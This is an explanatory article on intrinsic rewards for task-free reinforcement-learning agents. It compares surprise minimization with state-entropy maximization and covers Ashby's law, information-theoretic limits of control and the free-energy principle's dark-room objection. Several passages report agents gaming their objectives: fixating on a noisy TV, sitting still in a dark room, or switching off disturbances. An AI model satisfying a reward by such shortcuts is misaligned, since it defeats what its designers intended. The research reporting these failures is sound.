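# Surprise minimization and state-entropy maximization as drives toward control

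## Two opposite rewards for an agent that has no task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer usually defines the reward for a particular task, such as points for winning a game or a penalty when a simulated robot falls over. An intrinsic reward does not depend on a task, and the agent computes it from its own experience. Researchers use intrinsic rewards to study what an agent learns without a set goal, or to prepare it for later tasks.

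*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 rewards for agents that have no task, grouped by whether they measure the agent's prediction errors, the spread of the states it visits, or the link between its choices and what follows. Two of the simplest rewards are opposites. One is higher when the agent's experiences are improbable given what it has met so far, which pushes it to visit as many different states as it can. The other is higher when they are probable, which pushes it to avoid unexpected events. Both look like drives toward control, but for largely different reasons.

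### States, policies and bits

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the arrangement of blocks on a Tetris board. At each step the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves from state $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The agent's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Over a long run, the agent spends some share of its time in each state, and these shares make up the policy's visitation distribution, $d_\pi$.

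An agent in a square room of four cells can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. Five quantities from information theory describe what it does.

The surprise of an event with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. An event of probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and a certain event carries none.

Shannon entropy is average surprise, $H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. If an agent visits the four cells equally often, its visitation distribution has 2 bits of entropy, the maximum for four cells. If it stays in one corner, the entropy is 0 bits. An agent that spends half its time in one cell, a quarter in a second and an eighth in each of the others has an entropy of 1.75 bits.

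Conditional entropy, $H(Y\mid X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. Suppose the agent walks clockwise round the room forever. It visits every cell equally often, so the entropy of its visits is 2 bits, but the current cell determines the next one, so the conditional entropy of the next cell given the current one is 0. If the agent instead tosses a coin at every step to choose between clockwise and anticlockwise, it still visits every cell equally often, but the conditional entropy is 1 bit.

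Mutual information, $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The present cell gives 2 bits of information about the next cell for the clockwise walker and 1 bit for the coin tosser.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is the average extra surprise per event for an observer whose model is $q$ when the truth is $p$. For an observer who expects the agent to visit every state equally often, the extra surprise is 2 bits per step with the agent that stands in the corner and 0.25 bits per step with the 1.75-bit agent.

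The two rewards follow from these definitions. Let $p_\theta$ be a model that the agent fits to the states it has met so far. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, write the rewards side by side, and they differ by a single sign:

$$r_{\text{min}}=\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}),\qquad r_{\text{max}}=-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}).$$

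The first rewards familiar states and the second rewards surprising ones. The average surprise under the model equals $H(d_\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The KL term is never negative, so average surprise is an upper bound on $H(d_\pi)$, the entropy of the agent's state visits. Minimizing surprise therefore also limits the entropy. Maximizing surprise, however, does not guarantee high entropy, because an agent with a badly fitted model can be highly surprised while visiting only a narrow range of states.

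### Random actions are a different thing

People easily confuse varied states with varied actions, partly because researchers use "maximum entropy" for both. The clockwise walker never acts at random, so its actions have zero entropy given the state, but the states it visits have maximum entropy. An agent that presses random buttons on an unplugged machine has high-entropy actions, but the machine's state never changes.

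An agent that chooses its moves by coin toss covers a room of four cells as well as one that walks deliberately, but it does far worse in larger spaces. Along a corridor, 10,000 coin-toss steps typically leave it about 100 cells from where it began, while a straight walk covers all 10,000. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, argue more generally that schemes which add randomness to actions ignore the structure of the environment. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) lists action noise and bonuses for action entropy among the simple exploration strategies, and rewards based on state entropy among the more advanced ones. In a static maze experiment by Hugessen and colleagues, a policy trained to maximize surprise reached a much higher state entropy than a uniformly random one.

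### Paying for variety

State-entropy maximization means choosing the policy $\pi$ whose state-visitation distribution $d_\pi$ is as spread out as possible, or $\max_\pi H(d_\pi)$. The standard source is *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018), which starts from the question of "what is even possible in a given environment without a reward signal".

The direct approach, adjusting the policy a little at a time until entropy stops rising, has no guarantee of success. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which the policy halfway between two others has a lower entropy than those two have on average, so the problem is not concave and a search can get stuck. Entropy is concave in the visitation distribution itself, though, and their algorithm exploits this by keeping a mixture of policies:

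1. Estimate how much time the current mixture spends in each state.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy at that point. Up to a constant and a small smoothing term, this is the state's surprise, so rarely visited states pay best.
3. Ask a standard planner for a policy that does well on this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight, and start again.

For smooth objectives, the number of rounds needed to come within a given distance of the optimum does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not quite smooth, because its slope is infinite at zero, and smoothing it makes the bound depend on the number of states. Estimating how often the agent visits each state also requires running its policies over and over. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, avoid this step with an iterative calculation, which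 they tested in deterministic grid worlds.

That infinite slope also links entropy to reachability. Yang and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy gets there in bounded expected time. If a policy never visits some reachable state, diverting a tiny fraction of its time there raises the entropy by more than spending less time elsewhere can lower it, so the policy was not optimal. An exact maximizer therefore visits every state it can reach. The case for treating wide coverage as power is that the agent has shown it can reach many states, and a great many tasks amount to reaching a particular one.

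The demonstration is weaker than it looks, because an agent that eventually visits every state has not shown that it can reach a chosen one on request. Yang and colleagues treat that ability as the aim of a separate line of research, in which the agent learns a policy for each goal. They also describe an agent that begins each episode in one of two isolated rooms. The agent can never cross between the rooms, so its record includes both only because some episodes start in each.

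Coverage, the number of states visited at least once, is another measure. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes a language-model agent for every repeated observation. In an episode of fixed length, this maximizes the number of distinct observations but not necessarily entropy, which depends on how often each observation recurs. The 1.75-bit agent visits every cell in its room, yet its entropy is a quarter of a bit below the 2-bit maximum. Some papers, such as *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023), also define visitation entropy as the sum of the entropies of the agent's position at each time step. A clockwise walker that always starts in the same cell scores zero by that definition, because its position at every step is certain, but 2 bits by the share-of-time definition.

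Whether this kind of variety teaches an agent anything useful seems to depend on the environment. Keller and colleagues let agents explore under each intrinsic reward, then tested how well the agents' models of the world supported later tasks. On 25 simulated control problems with direct readings from the body, many entropy rewards beat random exploration. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agents saw as images, many of the same rewards did no better than random exploration. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study a three-state environment where one action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. They prove that every policy that maximizes state-visitation entropy instead chooses an uninformative random state and stays in it.

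### The noisy-TV problem

A novelty-seeking agent can satisfy its objective by watching random events that it cannot influence. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching a television showing static.

The four-cell room shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose one cell has a television that shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step, and the picture counts as part of the state. An agent that tours the cells evenly has 3 bits of entropy, 2 from its position and 1 from the pictures (4 bits for a quarter of the time). An agent that never leaves the television has 4 bits. An agent reaches the maximum, about 4.25 bits, by dividing its time equally among all 19 states (three plain cells and 16 pictures), so it spends 16 of every 19 steps in front of the television.

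*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy-TV problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers of 1991, which first rewarded prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent earned a reward for reaching the far end of a nine-room maze, plus an intrinsic reward for transitions it failed to predict. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although in some long runs the agent eventually reached the goal consistently. More experience does not solve the problem, because even an agent with a perfect model of the environment expects a reward equal to the entropy of the transition, which is high for a random channel change.

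*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a more recent experiment on the link between coverage and reach. One room of a four-room maze carries an extra random number that changes at every step, which raises the environment's total to 371 states. A novelty-seeking agent covered 91 percent of them, and a goal-seeking agent covered 36 percent. The novelty seeker also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. The difference in coverage is a poor measure of how much more capable the novelty seeker was, because many of the extra states differ only in a number that neither agent could affect.

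One proposed remedy ignores whatever the agent cannot control, but it fails when the agent can choose to produce the noise. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) gave an agent in a simple car-on-a-hill simulation an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. An agent using this remedy covered 90.9 percent of the car's states without the extra action and 12.8 percent with it. Their own method rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, which soon stops when the observations are random, and its coverage fell only from 76.5 to 67.0 percent. The robustness had a drawback in that test, since the method was well behind the best ones in the noise-free version. Hou and colleagues still call the general problem open.

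### Paying for steadiness

The result changes if the television is replaced with a ball that jumps to a random cell at every step, and the state records both the ball's position and the agent's. An agent that stands in the corner no longer has zero entropy, because the ball's position contributes 2 bits. To get back to zero, the agent has to catch the ball and hold it still, and it has to chase the ball through unfamiliar states first.

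The intuition behind surprise minimization as a drive toward control is that keeping a changing world steady takes skill, and more of it when the world can change in more ways. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which turned this intuition into a working algorithm, gives the example of people who build cities with homes, water and heating, and so keep their surroundings predictable despite cold and storms.

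The argument only works in some environments. Berseth and colleagues call an environment stable if the agent stays within a narrow range of states unless it acts in a coordinated way, and unstable if varied events happen even when the agent does nothing purposeful. An agent can minimize surprise in a stable environment by standing still, while a novelty seeker has to learn something. In an unstable environment, the novelty seeker can find novelty just by watching, and it is the surprise minimizer that has to act to keep surprise low.

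They also propose a measurement. Train a novelty seeker and a surprise minimizer, subtract the state entropy of a random policy from that of each, and add the two differences. A strongly negative sum marks an unstable environment, where random behaviour already produces about as much variety as a novelty seeker can find. Some of their results, in units of log-probability:

| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimizer minus random | Sum |
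|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (a shooting game) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The sum is a crude summary because large opposite effects can cancel. Gravitar's sum is near zero even though an agent there can raise its entropy a lot or lower it a lot. "Stable" and "unstable" are probably better treated as two separate questions, about how much the environment lets an agent add variety and how much it lets the agent remove it.

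Hugessen and colleagues built two small environments that come close to the pure cases. In one, a static maze, the surprise maximizer explored and found the goal, while the minimizer stood still. In the other, a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimizer learned to catch the butterflies because each catch removed a source of change, while the maximizer left them flying.

The minimizer in the maze had run into the dark-room problem, in which a surprise minimizer can satisfy its objective by staying where nothing happens. The name comes from an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscience theory that organisms act to keep what they sense predictable. Berseth and colleagues answer that realistic environments are unstable, so they offer few such places. This is more a premise of their work than a finding, since they chose their test environments for being unstable.

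## Control measured as the reduction of entropy

A surprise minimizer in an unstable environment has to hold part of the world steady despite outside disturbances. Engineers worked on this problem with thermostats and autopilots long before researchers studied it in learning agents. Some theorists described control as lowering entropy, so that a system which could have been in many states ends up in one of a few. Their theory gives an upper limit on how much a controller can lower entropy, given the actions and information available to it.

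### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, measured a set of possibilities by its variety, which is the number of distinguishable states or the base-2 logarithm of that number. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that tries to keep certain essential variables steady, such as body temperature, despite disturbances. If the regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, the results will differ. To cancel every disturbance, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in logarithmic form as

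$$V(E)\ \ge\ V(D)-V(R)-K,$$

where $V(E)$ is the variety left in the essential variables, $V(D)$ the variety of the disturbances, $V(R)$ the variety of the regulator's responses, and $K$ the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as insulation does in a house.

Suppose winds of eight strengths turn a boat 0, 1, 2, and so on to 7 degrees off course, and the rudder has two settings, which correct by 0 or 4 degrees. With the right setting each time, the boat is still 0 to 3 degrees off. The disturbances have 3 bits of variety, the rudder has 1, and 2 bits remain. The rudder would need eight settings to hold the course exactly.

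Keeping a result steady therefore requires varied responses. The rudder moves to hold the heading constant, so this variety differs from the kind a novelty seeker is rewarded for. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. On this view, a regulator is a correction channel and the disturbances are the noise.

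*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) objects that the law is only a "limited tautology", and that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss options. The counting depends on the premise that one response to two disturbances gives two results, which is often false. For example, a closed window keeps out every wind. A defender of the law can count the window under $K$, but then $K$ is just whatever the regulator's other responses don't explain. The exception matters for surprise minimizers because stopping disturbances at their source is a single response that cancels many of them.

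### How much feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that covers both cases. Let $X$ be the state of the system before the controller acts, $C$ the action that the controller chooses, and $X'$ the state afterwards. In open-loop control, the controller chooses without looking at the state, so $I(X;C)=0$. In closed-loop control, or feedback, a sensor makes the choice depend on the state. The limit is

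$$H(X)-H(X')\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C).$$

The left side is the entropy the controller removes. The first term on the right is the most entropy any one fixed action can remove without feedback, and the second is the information the controller has about the state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one additional bit of entropy.

The size of the open-loop term depends on which actions are available. Actions that only rearrange the states leave the entropy unchanged. Actions that merge several states into one can lower entropy without a sensor, as a handbrake does when it stops a car from any speed. Actions with random outcomes can raise entropy. In open-loop control, choosing among actions at random never lowers entropy more than the best single action does, because uncertainty about the action adds uncertainty about the result.

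Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof:

1. Once the sensor has given a reading $c$, the controller is in the position of an open-loop controller whose starting distribution is $p(x\mid c)$. Its action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ from there, so $H(X'\mid c)\ge H(X\mid c)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
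2. Averaging over the readings gives $H(X'\mid C)\ge H(X\mid C)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
3. Knowing $C$ cannot raise the average uncertainty about $X'$, so $H(X')\ge H(X'\mid C)$.
4. Together these give $H(X)-H(X')\le H(X)-H(X\mid C)+\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, and $H(X)-H(X\mid C)$ is the mutual information $I(X;C)$.

Their standard example is a fair bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can either leave alone or flip. Both actions only rearrange the two states, so the open-loop term is 0. With a perfect sensor, the controller has 1 bit of information. It flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, so the bit always ends at 0 and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

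If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, its error has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so each reading carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the controller follows the same rule as before, the bit ends at 1 exactly when the sensor was wrong. The final entropy is then 0.469 bits, so the controller has removed 0.531 bits, the most the bound allows.

A controller often falls short of the bound. If the bit starts at 1 only 20 percent of the time, its entropy is 0.722 bits and the same sensor supplies 0.358 bits of information, but the rule leaves 0.469 bits and so removes only 0.253. If the bit starts at 1 only 5 percent of the time, the rule raises the entropy from 0.286 to 0.469 bits, so the controller would do better to ignore its sensor. The shortfall comes from the third step of the proof, because after the action the reading still carries information about the state that the controller has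 not used.

The 2004 paper takes the open-loop maximum over every possible starting distribution, and the bound would fail otherwise. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of entropy. One lever moves a ball from box 2 to box 1 and has no effect on a ball in any other box. A second lever moves a ball from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. If the controller pulls either lever blindly, it removes half a bit. If it first learns from a sensor whether the ball is in boxes 1 and 2 or in boxes 3 and 4, which is 1 bit of information, it can always bring the ball to box 1. It then removes 2 bits, which is more than the 1.5 bits obtained by adding the sensor's information to the blind reduction. The bound still holds because either lever can remove a full bit when the ball is equally likely to be in either of the two boxes that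 the lever merges, so the open-loop maximum is 1 bit and the bound is 2 bits. The sensor adds more than 1 bit to the reduction because it lets the controller use each lever when it works best.

### Keeping a restless system steady

Some systems produce entropy on their own, so a controller needs a continuing supply of information to keep them steady. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, $x_{n+1}=rx_n(1-x_n)$, a standard example of chaos. Small differences in $x$ grow by an average factor of $e^{\lambda}$ at each step. Their controller nudged the parameter $r$ whenever $x$ came near a target value. Every available action stretches the differences, so the open-loop term is negative, and the controller needs at least $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits per step just to keep $x$ within the same range. For the four targets they tried, this minimum is between 0.25 and 0.79 bits per step.

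They simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each setting. When the sensor measured $x$ to a limited precision, the controller kept $x$ within nearly the narrowest range the bound allows. When the sensor's errors were random, the range was clearly wider. In one run they switched the controller off after 100 steps and the chaos returned at once, so an agent has to keep observing and correcting such a system to keep it calm.

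*Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) extends the entropy accounting to many control steps and finds that additional measurements lower the entropy further only if they provide new information. A second reading that repeats the first, including its error, gives no further reduction.

Knowledge alone also does not change the system. An observer who reads the bit without changing it knows its value, but the bit is as random as before to everyone else. Touchette and Lloyd count only the entropy of the state itself, which a controller can lower only by acting on the system. They compare feedback control to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that cools a gas by tracking its molecules.

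### Varied visits, predictable steps

The bound concerns a single change from $X$ to $X'$. Over a long run an agent has two different entropies, and people who speak of "low entropy" behaviour may mean either. One is the entropy of its visitation distribution, $H(d_\pi)$. The other is the entropy rate, the conditional entropy of the next state given the present one:

$$h_\pi=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t=s).$$

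An agent that tours eight rooms in a fixed order has an entropy rate of 0, like the clockwise walker, but its visitation entropy is 3 bits. If it instead jumps to a random room at every step, both entropies are 3 bits.

Knowing the present state cannot make the next one more uncertain on average, so the entropy rate never exceeds the visitation entropy. An agent that reduces its visitation entropy to half a bit therefore has an entropy rate of half a bit or less. A low entropy rate does not imply low visitation entropy, as the tour of eight rooms shows. Minimizing the entropy rate is less restrictive than minimizing surprise under a model of usual states, because it permits any amount of predictable change.

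### Trading task reward for predictability

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, chose the entropy rate because they wanted robots whose movements people and other machines can anticipate. Their agents do have a task, and they look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big]-k\,h_\pi.$$

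Here $R_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty for unpredictability.

Standard learning algorithms need a fixed cost for each action in each state, and the entropy rate does not supply one. The uncertainty about the next state depends partly on how randomly the policy picks its actions, so it changes whenever the policy does. The researchers replace it with a surrogate, the uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen its action $a$:

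$$\tilde h(s,a)=-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The surrogate, averaged over a policy's actions, is never larger than the true uncertainty. The two are equal if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The researchers prove that some deterministic policy minimizes the average surrogate. That policy also minimizes the true entropy rate, because any policy with a lower entropy rate would also have a lower average surrogate, which is impossible.

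The proof leaves two gaps. In a world without randomness, the surrogate is 0 for every policy, even one that chooses actions at random, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop doing so. The researchers accept this because it leaves the agent free to explore. They also assume that under any fixed policy the agent can get from every state to every other. This rules out policies that make a permanent change, such as switching a machine off and never turning it on again.

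In practice the agent does not know the probabilities. It trains a neural network to predict the next state and estimates the uncertainty from the squared prediction error, assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve. It therefore receives a penalty wherever its predictions are poor.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots, with ten trained agents per setting and 50 runs for each. The table gives the average task reward, with the entropy rate in brackets. The rate can be negative because the states are continuous, and only the differences between rates matter.

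| Robot | No penalty | $k=0.05$ | $k=0.25$ | $k=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3145 (0.74) | 3414 (−0.16) | 1794 (−1.51) | 1212 (−1.98) |
| Ant | 3014 (0.52) | 3185 (0.27) | 1612 (−4.77) | 1218 (−6.44) |
| Half-cheetah | 5192 (0.82) | 5116 (0.27) | 5687 (−0.37) | 4463 (−0.97) |

A small penalty made the robots more predictable with little or no loss of reward. The slight gains in reward at $k=0.05$ mean little, since results varied by more than 1,000 points within each setting. The researchers describe the rewards as near-optimal, which is accurate for small penalties but not for the largest, where the walker and the ant lost about 60 percent of their reward. The ant's runs also grew longer, from 808 steps to 986, while its movements shrank to a tiny part of their earlier range. It seems to have become predictable largely by staying in place, a milder form of the dark-room problem.

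In a highway simulation, agents with a penalty of $k=1$ slowed from an average speed of 5.62 to 5.05 and stopped overtaking. Their reward per step fell, but their average total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because their drives lasted longer.

A test in a small grid world bears more directly on disturbances. The agent had to reach a goal among moving obstacles, and it could stop them by pressing a switch, which took 0.05 off a reward of 1. The researchers designed the task expecting ordinary agents to leave the switch alone and dodge the obstacles. Agents that were also penalized for unpredictability consistently switched the obstacles off. In a companion task, where the agent had a 35 percent chance of spinning round on slippery ground, the penalized agents consistently took the safe path around it. Both tasks were designed to include an easy way to avoid the randomness, so they show that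 the penalty can lead an agent to remove a disturbance, but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

### Order and goals

Entropy depends on how probability is spread over the states, not on which states are likely. If the controller of the fair bit flips it whenever the sensor reads 0, the bit ends at 1 in 90 percent of cases, and the controller has again removed 0.531 bits. If 1 means that a pump has failed, this controller usually makes the pump fail, yet it gets the same score as the controller that usually keeps the pump running.

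Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy "a prerequisite to control" and add that control requires more. Limiting entropy is a prerequisite only when the goal is to confine a system to few states. Their later paper mentions engineers who want to mix or destabilize a system and therefore aim to raise its entropy.

The amount of entropy removed is also a poor guide to what other outcomes a controller could produce. An action that sets a bit to 0 from either state removes a full bit of entropy without any sensor, but a controller with only that action can never produce a 1. A controller that can keep or flip the bit removes no entropy without a sensor, but with one that reads the bit's state, it can produce either value. Touchette and Lloyd treat this second ability separately and call it controllability. A system is perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible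 target, some action is certain to lead there. Their bound does not settle whether power lies in keeping the world orderly or in being able to choose among outcomes.

The measure also leaves out energy, so two equally warm and steady houses would score the same even if one burned far more fuel. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, make this criticism of several information-based drives. For groups of interacting units, they propose measuring the predictability gained per unit of work.

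To build a goal into the mathematics, Touchette and Lloyd suggest minimizing either the distance to a target point or the KL divergence between the system's distribution and a chosen one. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis of feedback from entropy to a broader class of cost functions. But someone then has to supply the target or the cost function, which an intrinsic reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

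## The free-energy principle and the dark-room objection

According to the free-energy principle, a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston of University College London, the organism itself supplies the target. Its body and brain embody expectations about what it will sense, and it survives by keeping its sensations close to them. Surprise here means improbability under those expectations, whether or not the organism feels astonished. What counts as surprising therefore differs between organisms. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* gives the example of water, which suits a fish but not a bird.

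Friston's argument starts from the fact that living things persist. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, note that an organism spends nearly all its time in a small share of its possible states. A human body, for example, stays near 37 °C through summer and winter. The distribution over the organism's states therefore has low entropy, so an organism that persists must keep its average surprise low over the long run. Parr and Friston assume a steady state, in which the average over time equals the average over all the states the organism might be in. The argument applies to any organism that persists, but it does not establish that organisms measure their surprise or act to lower it.

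### Why free energy limits surprise

An organism cannot see the causes of its sensations directly. Let $o$ be an observation and $s$ the hidden state of the world behind it. The organism's generative model $p(o,s)$ gives the probability of each combination. To work out the surprise of an observation, $-\log p(o)$, the organism would have to add up $p(o,s)$ over every possible hidden state, and in any realistic world there are far too many. It can, however, hold a guess $q(s)$ about the hidden state and compute the variational free energy:

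$$F=\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}.$$

Since $p(o,s)=p(s\mid o)\,p(o)$, this equals

$$F=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)-\log p(o)\ \ge\ -\log p(o).$$

The KL term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The two are equal when the guess is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the observation.

Suppose a mouse expects to be in its burrow three quarters of the time. It expects cold air one time in six in the burrow and half the time outside. The probability of cold air is then 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, a surprise of 2 bits. If the mouse feels cold and is certain that it is outside, its free energy is 3 bits. Under its model, the burrow and outside are equally likely given the cold, so its overconfidence adds 1 bit. Changing its guess to fifty-fifty lowers the free energy to 2 bits. The mouse can lower it further only by moving to warmer air, which has a surprise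 of 0.4 bits.

Perception lowers free energy by improving the guess, and action lowers it by changing the observation. Friston calls the combined process active inference. Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is the divergence of the guess from the organism's prior beliefs and accuracy is how well the guess accounts for the observation. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) relates complexity to the resources needed to update those prior beliefs.

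*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that an agent that minimizes free energy minimizes an upper bound on surprise rather than surprise itself. The mouse's first improvement, from 3 bits to 2, left the air as cold as before.

### Why an animal would leave the dark room

If organisms avoid surprise, an animal should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In an early paper, quoted in the forum post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, Friston describes this objection as the invariable first response of "friends and colleagues".

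Hunger doesn't solve the dark-room problem, because an agent whose only aim is to avoid prediction errors has no reason to get up if its starvation is predictable. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, cite the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that a person lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that their hunger would get worse and that they would then die.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection in a dialogue between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents the objection as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the agent's best strategy is to shut out all sensation. If surprise depends on how the agent interprets the world, and any interpretation is allowed, the theory is true by definition.

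Friston accepts that surprise depends on the agent. A dark room minimizes $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensations (here written $s$), whereas his principle concerns $H(s\mid m)$, their average surprise under the agent's model $m$. Although the notation resembles a conditional entropy, this is the average surprise defined earlier, which equals entropy plus a KL term. An animal built for a rich, changing environment finds the dark room surprising and leaves.

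Suppose an animal expects to spend half its time seeing forest, a quarter seeing meadow, an eighth seeing a stream, and an eighth in darkness. If it stays in permanent darkness, its sensations have zero entropy, but its surprise is 3 bits at every moment. If it divides its time as it expects to, its surprise averages 1.75 bits, so it can reduce its surprise by leaving the dark.

The animal would experience even less surprise, 1 bit per moment, if it stared at the forest forever. So expecting variety isn't enough to make an animal seek it if the animal's expectations cover only how often each scene occurs. Friston answers that a model of a changing world must include wandering from one sensation to another. An animal that expects to move on after an hour in the forest would find a second hour there surprising. This fixes the example, but it makes the explanation depend even more on the animal's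 expectations.

Some animals do live in dark places. Friston and colleagues mention troglophiles, which are adapted to caves, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* suggests that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark, while a human would not.

### Can any behaviour count against the principle?

The reply solves the dark-room problem, but it also lets the principle explain any behaviour. For any behaviour, one can write down a model that gives probability 1 to the sensations that behaviour produces. Under that model the behaviour has zero surprise, so it is optimal. An observer who is free to choose the model afterwards can explain both an animal that leaves the room and one that stays.

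Thornton illustrates this with four camera robots that film football matches, all of them surprise minimizers, when a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture:

- The first judges colours by the light and solid objects in a stadium. It moves about to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier.
- The second judges them by the statistics of the image itself, in which a blob is quite normal. It does nothing.
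- The third considers patches without texture improbable. It wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag.
- The fourth understands that an elephant is standing on the pitch, and flees.

Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. But a creature that expects darkness and sits in darkness has an average surprise of zero, the lowest possible. Starvation rules it out in most places. Friston more or less grants this when he says that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", a tautology that he calls deliberate and compares to the one in natural selection. The comparison is fair, but biologists get predictions from natural selection by measuring traits and environments separately from survival, and a free-energy theorist would need a similar way to find out what an animal expects.

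The psychologists Sun and Firestone argue that the free-energy principle risks a problem that behaviourism faced in the 1950s. B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they reinforced themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or trivially true. Sun and Firestone raise the same objection to the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict they will. They also ask why a thirsty person who predicts drinking should get up and drink, when dropping the prediction would remove the error just as well.

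*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) answers that some predictions are optimistic and resist evidence. The body keeps predicting adequate glucose through a famine, and the resulting error drives the search for food. A prediction's resistance to evidence depends on its precision, roughly the organism's confidence in it. Precision can change, so a hunger striker's social expectations can temporarily outweigh the expectation of being fed. Van de Cruys et al. also maintain that the theory is testable because, once a researcher has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

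In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone respond with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip for nutrients and a thermostat for warmth. The room satisfies every bodily expectation, but people would still want to leave. The theorist could add expectations of friends and mountain walks, but these look like ordinary desires under another name. Pessimistic predictions raise a separate problem. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash to prevent it, but the theory seems to imply that the prediction should make them more likely to drink too much.

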